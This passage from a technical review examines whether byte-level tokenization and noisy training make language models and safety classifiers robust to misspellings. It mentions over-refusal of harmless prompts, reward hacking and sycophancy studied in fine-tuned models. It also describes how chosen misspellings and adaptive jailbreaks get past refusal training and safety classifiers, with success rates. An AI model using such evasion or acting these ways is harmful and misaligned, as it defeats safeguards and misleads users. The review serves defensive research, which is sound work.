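where v runs over all possible bytes. When H rises above a threshold, a new patch begins. In "George R.R. Martin", for example, the "G" and the first "e" are hard to predict, so each starts a patch. The rest of the name is easy to predict and stays in the same patch as that "e".

A typo can move these boundaries, so BLT can break up a misspelled word too. After "pengu", the next letter is almost certainly "i", so entropy is low. After "pneg", many letters are plausible, so entropy may rise above the threshold, causing BLT to start a new patch mid-word. But BLT has no fixed vocabulary of patches, so its encoder can build a representation of any patch from its bytes.

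BLT also gives each byte extra embeddings for the sequences of three to eight bytes that end at that byte, so a typo changes more of BLT's input than one byte. Changing one letter in the middle of a text alters 33 of these sequences: three of length three, four of length four, and so on up to eight of length eight.

Bolmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is even closer to a subword model. Minixhofer and colleagues built it from Olmo 3 and kept the original transformer. They trained a boundary predictor to end patches where Olmo 3's tokenizer would end tokens. The score for a boundary after byte t is

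bₜ = ½ (1 − cos(W₁eₜ₊₁, W₂eₜ)),

where eₜ and eₜ₊₁ are the encoder's activations at that byte and the next one, W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, and cos measures how similar the two results are. A boundary is likely where neighbouring bytes look very different.

The predictor looks one byte ahead because tokenizers also use later letters. For instance, it can end a patch after "flower" in "flowerbed", where the next letter is "b", but not in "flowers". It quickly learned to match the tokenizer's boundaries more than 99% of the time. Bolmo therefore probably breaks misspelled words in many of the same places as Olmo 3.

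Bolmo also keeps part of the old vocabulary by adding to each byte the embedding of the longest Olmo 3 token that ends there. With the toy vocabulary, the third letter of "lower" would get the embedding of "low", while the third letter of "lwoer" would get only that of "o", so the misspelled word would lose its usual token here too.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), by Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, describes a simpler design that avoids such boundary changes. It splits text only at spaces, and a small encoder turns the letters of each word into one embedding, so "lower" and "lwoer" are both single units. A typo can change the boundaries only if it adds or removes a space, which makes the design useful for testing the effect of misspelling without fragmentation.

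### How much more robust are byte-level models?

The most controlled comparison of tokenizers is *TokSuite* (2026), by Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, who trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each. The models had the same architecture, training data sources and number of training steps, but each used a different existing tokenizer. Any token shared by two tokenizers started with the same embedding in both models.

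The researchers then tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions, such as naming the capital of France, and on versions that native speakers had altered in realistic ways. They measured the share of accuracy lost,

(clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / clean accuracy.

The table shows the loss for three of the tokenizers and the average for all 14. The first two columns cover English only.

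| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors | Typos, scanning errors and other noise | Average over all kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 22% |
| TokenMonster (subwords) | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 (BPE) | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| All 14 | 11% | 15% | 24% |

In the two English columns, using bytes instead of the Llama 3.2 tokenizer removed about two thirds of the loss from spelling and grammar errors but almost none of the loss from typos and other noise. The test had only 40 basic questions per language, each with several altered versions, so small differences between tokenizers don't mean much.

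The best tokenizer overall was TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens learned only from English. It looks ahead before choosing a split and limits how many different token sequences can represent the same word. For example, many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, but TokenMonster treats them alike. Altıntaş and colleagues think this consistency explains its robustness. A more consistent subword tokenizer may therefore help as much as switching to bytes.

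Cleaning up the text first can help even more. When the questions used decorative Unicode letters, the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average, and the byte-level model lost just as much. Each of these letters takes several bytes, so the byte sequence changes completely. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11%, because that tokenizer converts decorative letters to plain ones before splitting the text.

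Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or the amount of training. Models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer lost 26% of their accuracy at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. This conclusion may be too strong for typos in English, where ByT5's byte-level tokenizer did only slightly better than the average tokenizer.

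Neitemeier and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They compared their word-based design with BPE models at three sizes, using the same training data and about the same computation. Their models lost less accuracy under every kind of letter change they tested. On text in capitals, the BPE models' accuracy fell three times as much. Given the opening "The quick brwon", their model continued with "fox jumps over the lazy dog", while the BPE model produced "-out of the 1980s".

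However, some of the new design's robustness may come from its extra parameters. For the same amount of computation, the main part of its largest model had 9.2 billion parameters, compared with 7.0 billion in the BPE model. The new design also still lost accuracy on text in capitals, although capitals don't change where it splits words, so unfamiliar letters can reduce accuracy even without fragmentation.

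BLT provides evidence on the role of training data. Pagnoni and colleagues tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. The table shows accuracy on clean text and average accuracy over five kinds of letter noise.

| Model, all with about 8 billion parameters | Clean text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| BLT | 80.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 model trained on the same data | 79.1% | 56.9% |
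| Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much data | 80.7% | 64.3% |

With the same training data, the byte-level model was 7.4 points better on noisy text. But Llama 3.1, which uses an ordinary tokenizer, matched it. Apparently, much more pretraining or different data can make a subword model just as robust on average. This fits the coverage explanation, since a larger dataset contains more misspellings and odd formatting.

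CANINE, the character-based model that Tao and colleagues tested, lost about a third less performance than the subword models under character noise. Across these comparisons, removing subwords prevented between almost none and about two thirds of the damage, depending on the model and the kind of error.

### Converting subword models to bytes

Developers don't have to train a byte-level model from scratch. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), Bao, Leng and colleagues trained byte-level versions of Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B to imitate the originals. They measured robustness on HellaSwag with the score

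100 × (noisy accuracy − 25%) / (clean accuracy − 25%),

which subtracts the 25% that a model would get by guessing. A model that does as well on noisy text as on clean text scores 100.

The conversion alone did not make the models more robust. The Llama model scored 59.7 before conversion and 59.1 when it read bytes but still wrote tokens. The Qwen model scored 68.3 and 65.8, respectively. Versions that both read and wrote bytes scored even lower, at 55.4 for Llama and 53.4 for Qwen.

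One likely reason is that the converted models learned to end a patch just before each space. This works on normal text, but when a space separates every letter, each letter becomes its own patch, and when spaces are missing, the model has trouble placing sensible boundaries. Bao and colleagues tried penalizing boundaries at spaces, but this didn't really help. Although the gap between clean and noisy accuracy shrank from 19.6 to 14.5 points, clean accuracy fell from 72.9% to 58.5%, and the robustness score also fell slightly.

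The researchers then fine-tuned the original Llama model and its byte-reading version on noisy HellaSwag questions. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Kind of noise | Subword model | Byte-reading model |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals with a space after every letter | 46.62% → 46.59% | 48.78% → 56.07% |
| Missing letters | 52.03% → 59.32% | 52.30% → 58.30% |
| Random capitals | 53.76% → 57.61% | 51.77% → 56.40% |
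| Repeated letters | 49.05% → 58.55% | 48.74% → 56.38% |
| All capitals | 69.12% → 64.10% | 64.83% → 67.68% |

On text with spaces between the letters, training raised the byte-level model's accuracy by more than 7 points but did not improve the subword model's. Bao and colleagues see the subword model's lack of improvement as a hard limit that comes from a fixed vocabulary.

Other results suggest that the limit is less strict. In Pagnoni and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 scored 61.3% on letter-spaced text and BLT scored 57.9%. Llama 3.1 had far more pretraining than BLT, but its score shows that a subword model can learn to read such text. The subword model in Bao and colleagues' experiment may have needed more varied examples or a different training setup.

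After training on noisy text, the subword model was slightly more accurate than the byte-level model on the errors most like typos, which were missing letters, repeated letters and random capitals. Averaged over all five kinds of noise, the byte-level model was ahead by only 1.7 points. A developer who can train on noisy text may therefore gain little from also replacing the tokenizer.

### Misspellings chosen to fool a model

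The benchmark comparisons measure average accuracy under noise. A model can handle most typos well and still fail on a few, and someone trying to get past a safety system can look for those few.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tested classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. For each review, they searched for a change to one or two letters that made the classifier wrong. They counted a review as correctly classified only if the search failed.

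| Input | No change | One chosen letter change | Two chosen letter changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The classifiers that read characters or word pieces lost the most accuracy. After one change, the whole-word classifier kept 74% of its original accuracy, the character classifier kept 46%, and BERT, which reads word pieces, kept 51%.

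Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different inputs that a search can produce. A whole-word classifier replaces any word it doesn't know with the same "unknown" symbol. Most misspellings of "beautiful" therefore look identical to it, and trying more of them doesn't help. A character classifier receives a different input for every misspelling, and any one of those might give the wrong answer. They call this property sensitivity and measure it as

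number of distinct inputs / number of misspellings tried.

Ten misspellings of "beautiful" give a sensitivity of 0.1 if they all become the unknown symbol, and 1 if the model receives ten different byte sequences. A search for misspellings that get past refusal training would therefore have many distinct inputs to try on a byte-level chat model, although a well-trained model might respond to most of them in the same way.

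However, an unknown symbol is a poor defence when one word makes a text harmful. A film review usually has other words that reveal its tone, but a safety classifier that loses the key word may have little other evidence. This may help explain why Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, found the opposite pattern in hate-speech detection. They tested typos, changes to word boundaries and added harmless words. A combination of two kinds of change completely broke the word-based classifiers but only badly weakened the character-based ones.

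Their study also shows how unknown words can mislead a classifier. One word-based model seemed unusually good at recognizing that offensive comments weren't hate speech, but it had learned to associate the symbol for unknown words with harmless text. On average, that symbol replaced over 40% of the words in each sentence. If a misspelling turns a hateful word into the same symbol, this association makes the comment look harmless.

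Other differences may have contributed to the result. The character-based classifiers were simple models that used sequences of one to five characters. In the original versions, they were trained on Wikipedia comments and the word-based classifiers on Twitter posts. Even so, the two studies suggest that reading smaller units helps a classifier keep some evidence from a misspelled word, but also gives an attacker more variations to try.

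### A refusal test with Bolmo

None of these studies measured whether a byte-level chat model refuses misspelled harmful requests. The models in *TokSuite*, for instance, had only pretraining.

Bolmo could make such a test possible without the usual differences in safety training, because it can take over Olmo 3's later training without being trained again. Minixhofer and colleagues did this by adding a difference in weights:

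W new = W Bolmo + (W trained Olmo 3 − W base Olmo 3).

They tested it with a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions with reinforcement learning. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, Bolmo's score rose from 31.1% to 67.4%. That version of Olmo 3 scored 66.9%.

Researchers could try the same with Olmo 3 Instruct, whose safety data is public:

1. Add the difference between the Instruct and base weights to Bolmo.
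2. Check that Bolmo and Olmo 3 refuse correctly spelled harmful requests, and answer correctly spelled harmless ones, at similar rates.
3. Give both models the same misspelled requests, harmful and harmless, and compare how much their refusal rates change.

Refusal might not carry over. The method changes only the transformer layers, so Bolmo's encoder and decoder stay as they were before the later training. Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) explains that this works because resetting Olmo 3's embeddings to their earlier values doesn't hurt performance, which may not be true of other model families. Refusal may also be more fragile than instruction following, because it depends heavily on activations at the formatting tokens just before the response, and Bolmo's encoder probably saw little chat formatting in training.

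The comparison also needs a version of Olmo 3 trained on the same additional data as Bolmo. That data included spelling exercises, which could improve a model's handling of typos whatever its tokenizer. Minixhofer and colleagues already trained such a version, so researchers could add the Instruct weights to it as well. They should leave its embeddings unchanged, just as the encoder and decoder stay unchanged in Bolmo.

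A comparison of Bolmo with the original Olmo 3 should also count refusals separately from harmful answers. Bolmo scored 75% on tests of character understanding, compared with 56% for Olmo 3. Bolmo might therefore understand misspelled requests better and give more useful harmful answers, even if it refused just as often.

If misspelling weakened refusal much less in Bolmo than in Olmo 3, that would be good evidence for the tokenization explanation. If it weakened refusal equally in both, the result would be harder to interpret, because Bolmo learned to copy the tokenizer's boundaries and might break up misspelled words in the same way.

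Researchers could solve this problem by setting the boundaries themselves. A subword model can't read "lwo" as one token unless that string is in its vocabulary, but Bolmo can treat any sequence of bytes as a patch. Researchers could therefore vary the spelling and the boundaries independently.

| | Usual boundaries of "lower" | Boundaries after the typo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling | low + er | l + o + w + er |
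| Misspelled | lwo + er | l + w + o + er |

The most informative case is lwo + er, which has the wrong letters but the usual boundaries. If the model refused requests with such patches as often as correctly spelled ones, the changed boundaries would explain the weaker refusal. If it still refused less often, the unfamiliar spelling would by itself explain at least some of the difference. To separate these effects, researchers would also have to remove the token embeddings that Bolmo adds to its bytes, since those change with the spelling. Minixhofer and colleagues found that a larger encoder can generally compensate for removing them.

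## Training on misspelled examples in translation, safety classifiers and chat models

Developers can also keep the tokenizer and add misspelled copies of training examples to the data, leaving the desired output unchanged. This method is called noisy augmentation. No dataset can contain every misspelling, so the method's success depends largely on whether a model trained on some kinds of misspelling can also handle others.

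### Translation systems and unfamiliar noise

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) first tested three systems trained only on clean text. The table shows their BLEU scores for translation from German to English. The keyboard slips changed one letter in every word. The human errors came from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' essays and replaced about 40% of the words.

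| What the system reads | Clean text | Keyboard slips | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords (BPE) | 34.2 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| Characters, combined into words | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Characters only | 30.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 |

The BPE system's score fell the most, as we would expect if tokenization explained the drop. But the two character-based systems have no subwords to fragment, and their scores still fell by more than half on text with human errors.

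Belinkov and Bisk then added noise to the training data of a simpler system, which represents each word by the average of its letters' embeddings. An average doesn't depend on the order of the letters, so "noise" and "nosie" have the same representation, and the system scores the same on scrambled text as on clean text. The table shows its BLEU scores for French-to-English translation.

| Training text | Clean or scrambled text | Keyboard slips | Human errors |
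|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Keyboard slips | 31.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Human errors | 26.9 | 5.3 | 27.5 |
| Keyboard slips and human errors | 31.3 | 26.9 | 24.2 |

Training on one kind of noise helped a lot with that kind and hardly at all with the other. Training on human errors also lowered the score on clean text by 7 points. Training on a mixture of both worked fairly well but was unstable. When the researchers added scrambled words to the mixture, every French score fell to about 3, even though scrambling a word doesn't change the input this system receives. A more capable network, which detects short letter patterns, learned to handle every kind of noise when they trained it on a mixture.

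Training on random letter changes may prepare a system poorly for human errors because people make other kinds of mistakes. The Czech errors, from essays by non-native speakers, included confused consonants, wrong grammatical endings and colloquial forms.

Correcting the spelling before translation helped only a little. Human spelling errors lowered Google Translate's French score from 43.3 to 16.7, and Google's spelling corrector raised it to 21.4. In Czech, the corrector made the translations slightly worse. Spelling correctors have probably improved a lot since then.

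### A better mixture of noise

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) showed that the right mixture of random noise can prepare a system for human errors. They deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letters in about 40% of the training words, but did not train the system on human errors. The table shows BLEU scores without and with the training noise, at the highest rate of human errors they tested.

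| Translation into English from | Clean text | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 → 33.5 | 12.5 → 23.3 |
| French | 39.6 → 39.9 | 11.5 → 19.4 |
| Czech | 27.5 → 27.1 | 16.6 → 18.9 |

The training recovered half of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech, and it changed the scores on clean text by less than a point.

Deleted letters mattered most. Training on the other three kinds of noise without deletions gave a German score of only 15.0 on text with human errors, while training on deletions alone gave 17.4. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions, neither of which Belinkov and Bisk had used, help because they change the distances between letters, so the system learns not to depend on exact positions.

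This system also builds its representation of each word from characters, so noisy training can't have helped by making broken-up subwords familiar. At least in translation, then, unfamiliar spelling reduces quality even when no subwords are broken up, and adding misspellings to the training data recovers part of the loss.

The training made little difference on Reddit posts. Between English and French, the score rose by half a point in one direction and fell by half a point in the other. Niu and colleagues found much the same with BPE-dropout on text written by internet users. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that such posts differ from standard text mainly in vocabulary and style. A short form like "catho" for "catholique" is also much further from the full word than a typo is.

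### A safety classifier trained on noisy text

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) used noisy augmentation to train a 600-million-parameter classifier that labels Russian and English text as safe or unsafe. Of its 464,092 training examples, 52,493 (11.3%) are augmented. Most of these are existing examples altered with eight kinds of character noise. The rest are jailbreak-style requests and harmless counterparts.

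The augmented examples include both safe and unsafe text, so the classifier can't simply treat noise as a sign of harm. About 45% of the augmented requests are harmful, compared with 42% of all requests in the training data.

The main test used 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian, matched by topic. A harmful request about drugs, for instance, had a harmless counterpart about pharmacology. The researchers altered each request in eight ways, five of which also occur in the training data.

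| Change to the request | In the training data? | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Five kinds of character noise, average | Yes | 11.3% | 15.9% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewording | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

On average, the classifier missed 14% of harmful requests altered in the three ways it wasn't trained on, not much more than the 11% it missed for the changes it was trained on. But lower case hardly alters a text, and the training data included random capitals, which may have prepared the classifier for text all in capitals. The classifier missed nearly a third of the requests that were reworded informally. Informal rewording resembles the training noise least, but it may simply be the hardest of the changes. The researchers didn't test the same classifier without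 noisy training, so it is unclear how much the training helped with any of the three.

Earlier versions of the classifier provide more direct evidence. One early version missed 63% of harmful requests whose letters had been replaced according to a fixed scheme, compared with 36% when its training data included this kind of noise. Another early version, trained on a scheme that differed from the test's for only a few letters, missed 68%. After the developers matched the two schemes and rebalanced the data, the rate was 12.5%. They also made other changes, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference. Even so, robustness to one substitution scheme seems to carry over poorly to a slightly different one.

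False alarms also increased, from 5.3% of the harmless requests in their original form to an average of 13.9% after the eight changes and 26% after the letter substitution. Including both labels in the noisy data evidently didn't prevent this. Noise may hide the words that distinguish a question about pharmacology from one about drugs.

Oblakov and colleagues tried six further rounds of training data and one change to the training objective, but could not reduce missed requests and false alarms at the same time. A drop in one repeatedly came with a rise in the other. One round lowered false alarms on the letter substitution from 26% to 22% but raised the share of altered harmful requests that the classifier missed from 9.7% to 11.6%.

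A larger classifier might handle the altered requests better. The researchers also tested two sizes of Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of safety classifiers, on these requests. The 600-million-parameter version missed 21% of the harmful requests and flagged 12% of the harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 15% and flagged 5%.

### Consistency training for chat models

A classifier's training data needs only a label for each text, but a chat model has to learn a whole response. In consistency training, which Aswal and Jaiswal used in their repair, the model itself generates that response. The developer pairs a clean prompt x with an altered version x̃.

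Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In the output-based version, the model first writes a response y to the clean prompt. It is then trained with the ordinary SFT loss to produce y from the altered prompt x̃. Aswal and Jaiswal's output matching is closely related, but it compares all the next-token probabilities rather than one written response.

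The activation-based version minimizes the average of

‖h(x̃) − h₀(x)‖²

over layers and token positions, where h is the list of activations in the model being trained and h₀ the list in the original model. It covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. For a misspelled request, those would be the tokens after the last typo. They would include the formatting tokens just before the response, where the signal for refusal seems to be easiest to measure.

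Irpan and colleagues trained each model on 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model, each made up of a clean request and an altered version of it. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean request and answered the altered one. The alterations included role-play, text added before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests with a harmful one among them. They don't mention misspelling.

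The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For comparison, the model was also trained with DPO, using its response to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its response to the altered prompt as the rejected one.

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless but alarming questions answered | Harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
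| Output-based | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation-based | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

Output-based training stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled them. Activation-based training had much less effect on jailbreaks. Matching activations also did little to improve safety in Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment.

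Refusals of harmless prompts increased less in other models. In Gemma 3 27B, output-based training lowered the jailbreak rate from 76% to 11%, while the share of harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks that the model answered fell from 97% to 89%. The estimates for harmless prompts are rough because the two test sets contained only 86 and 105 prompts.

Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out training examples that teach a model to answer harmless prompts that look harmful, though they expect such examples to reduce over-refusal. Consistency training could easily supply them for misspellings. A developer could pair "How do I blow up a balloon?" with a misspelled version and train the model to give its normal answer to both.

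### Training on the model's current responses

In output-based consistency training, the target responses stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, developed a version that avoids this:

1. The model being trained writes a response y to the altered prompt x̃.
2. A frozen copy of the original model calculates how likely each token of y would be after the clean prompt x.
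3. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the frozen copy finds less likely than the model does, and raises the probability of those it finds more likely.

For each token, the difference is

δₜ = log π(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the model being trained and π₀ the frozen copy. Suppose the model begins its response to the altered prompt with "Sure", which it gives a probability of 60%. If the frozen copy gives "Sure" only 1% after the clean prompt, δ is about 4.1, and training makes that opening less likely.

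Han and colleagues trained on just 100 harmful requests, each paired with a version that added a role or a fictional scenario. The training data did not include misspellings or other letter changes. On 100 new requests altered in the same general way as the training requests, both output-based and on-policy training lowered the attack success rate from 32–38% to at most 4%.

In a harder test, another language model learned to write jailbreaks against each trained model separately. The table shows the share of 83 harmful requests for which at least one jailbreak succeeded.

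| Model | No consistency training | Output-based | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The 0% for gpt-oss-20b after output-based training means little, because the training badly damaged the model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 91% to 7%, so it may have been unable to give a useful answer to anything. With on-policy training instead, it scored 88%.

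However, the word "minimal" in the paper's title doesn't fit every model. After on-policy training, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 81% to 59% on the same problems and from 57% to 38% on difficult science questions. The comparison may also be unfair to the output-based version, since Han and colleagues trained it at ten times the learning rate.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that consistency training can carry over to prompts unlike those in the training data. One experiment used prompts with biographical facts that make a model speak as a particular person. Output-based training on 200 pairs about one historical figure stopped the model from adopting any of the 44 identities tested, 43 of which were new. Output-based training also carried over from jailbreaks to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

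But the transfer depended on the method. When users repeatedly rejected a model's answers, all three activation-based methods in the study made its responses more distressed. The study didn't include misspellings either, so it is still unknown whether consistency training on some kinds of typo protects a chat model against others.

### Can consistency training make a model less safe?

Consistency training assumes that the model responds well to the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned models to misbehave in specific ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the output-based and activation-based versions.

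These two versions reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 49 and 55 percentage points, but increased sycophancy by 10 and 19 points. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic on many clean prompts, so the target responses contained the sycophancy that training was meant to remove.

This objection doesn't apply directly when the model already refuses the clean request, because the training target is then a refusal. Irpan and colleagues used only pairs that met this condition. Without that filter, consistency training can at best make a model refuse misspelled requests as often as clean ones. In Aswal and Jaiswal's tests, Llama-3-8B rarely gave harmful answers to the English requests but often gave them to the misspelled mixed-language ones, so it had a lot to gain. Mistral-7B often gave harmful answers to both, so unfiltered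 consistency training would have trained it on its own harmful answers and left it still giving them.

Larsen found that responses can vary from one attempt to the next, so a single refusal is also weak evidence that the model reliably refuses a request. A developer could sample several responses to each clean request and keep the pair only if the model refuses every time.

The filter also has to catch wrongful refusals of harmless prompts. If a model refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, consistency training will teach it to refuse the misspelled question too. Irpan and colleagues' filter would not catch the original refusal, because it only checks that the model refuses harmful requests.

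Africa and Mani also report that consistency training may weaken refusal. The average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after the training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. These models had learned to misbehave in other ways, and the training targeted those behaviours rather than refusal. StrongREJECT scores also increase with useful detail, so part of the rise could come from more coherent answers. Still, the result is a good reason to test refusal again after any consistency training, even on models that refused reliably before.

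### Why refusal is harder than translation

Translating a misspelled sentence requires working out what it means, but a chat model can refuse a misspelled request without understanding it. It can therefore learn to refuse anything that looks odd, as may have happened in Li and colleagues' SFT runs.

Mistakes on harmless text also matter more than they do in translation. A translation system that handles typos slightly worse still gives most users something useful, whereas a refusal gives them nothing. Most people who misspell a request mean no harm. Suppose one in 1,000 misspelled requests is harmful. At HiveTraceGuard-Pro's average error rates on altered text, a filter would catch 88 of the 100 harmful requests in every 100,000, but it would also block almost 14,000 harmless ones. A real filter would probably block fewer, because the harmless requests in that test were deliberately close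 to harmful topics. On unaltered text, the classifier flagged 5.3% of the harmless requests matched by topic, but only 1.6% of those in a broader set.

The third difference is that people trying to get past refusal training can choose the noise. Ordinary typos don't depend on a translation system's weaknesses, so the system's average score on realistic errors is a reasonable guide to how well it will work. An attacker can look for kinds of changes that training left out and needs only one success. In Han and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B resisted every fixed jailbreak after output-based training, but an adaptive attacker succeeded on 17% of the requests.

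A test of noisy augmentation for refusal should therefore leave whole kinds of misspelling out of the training data, as Karpukhin and colleagues did with human errors. It should also include attacks that adapt to the trained model and harmless prompts with the same misspellings. Better accuracy on an ordinary task, such as classifying Tao and colleagues' noisy film reviews, is not enough, because it doesn't require the model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
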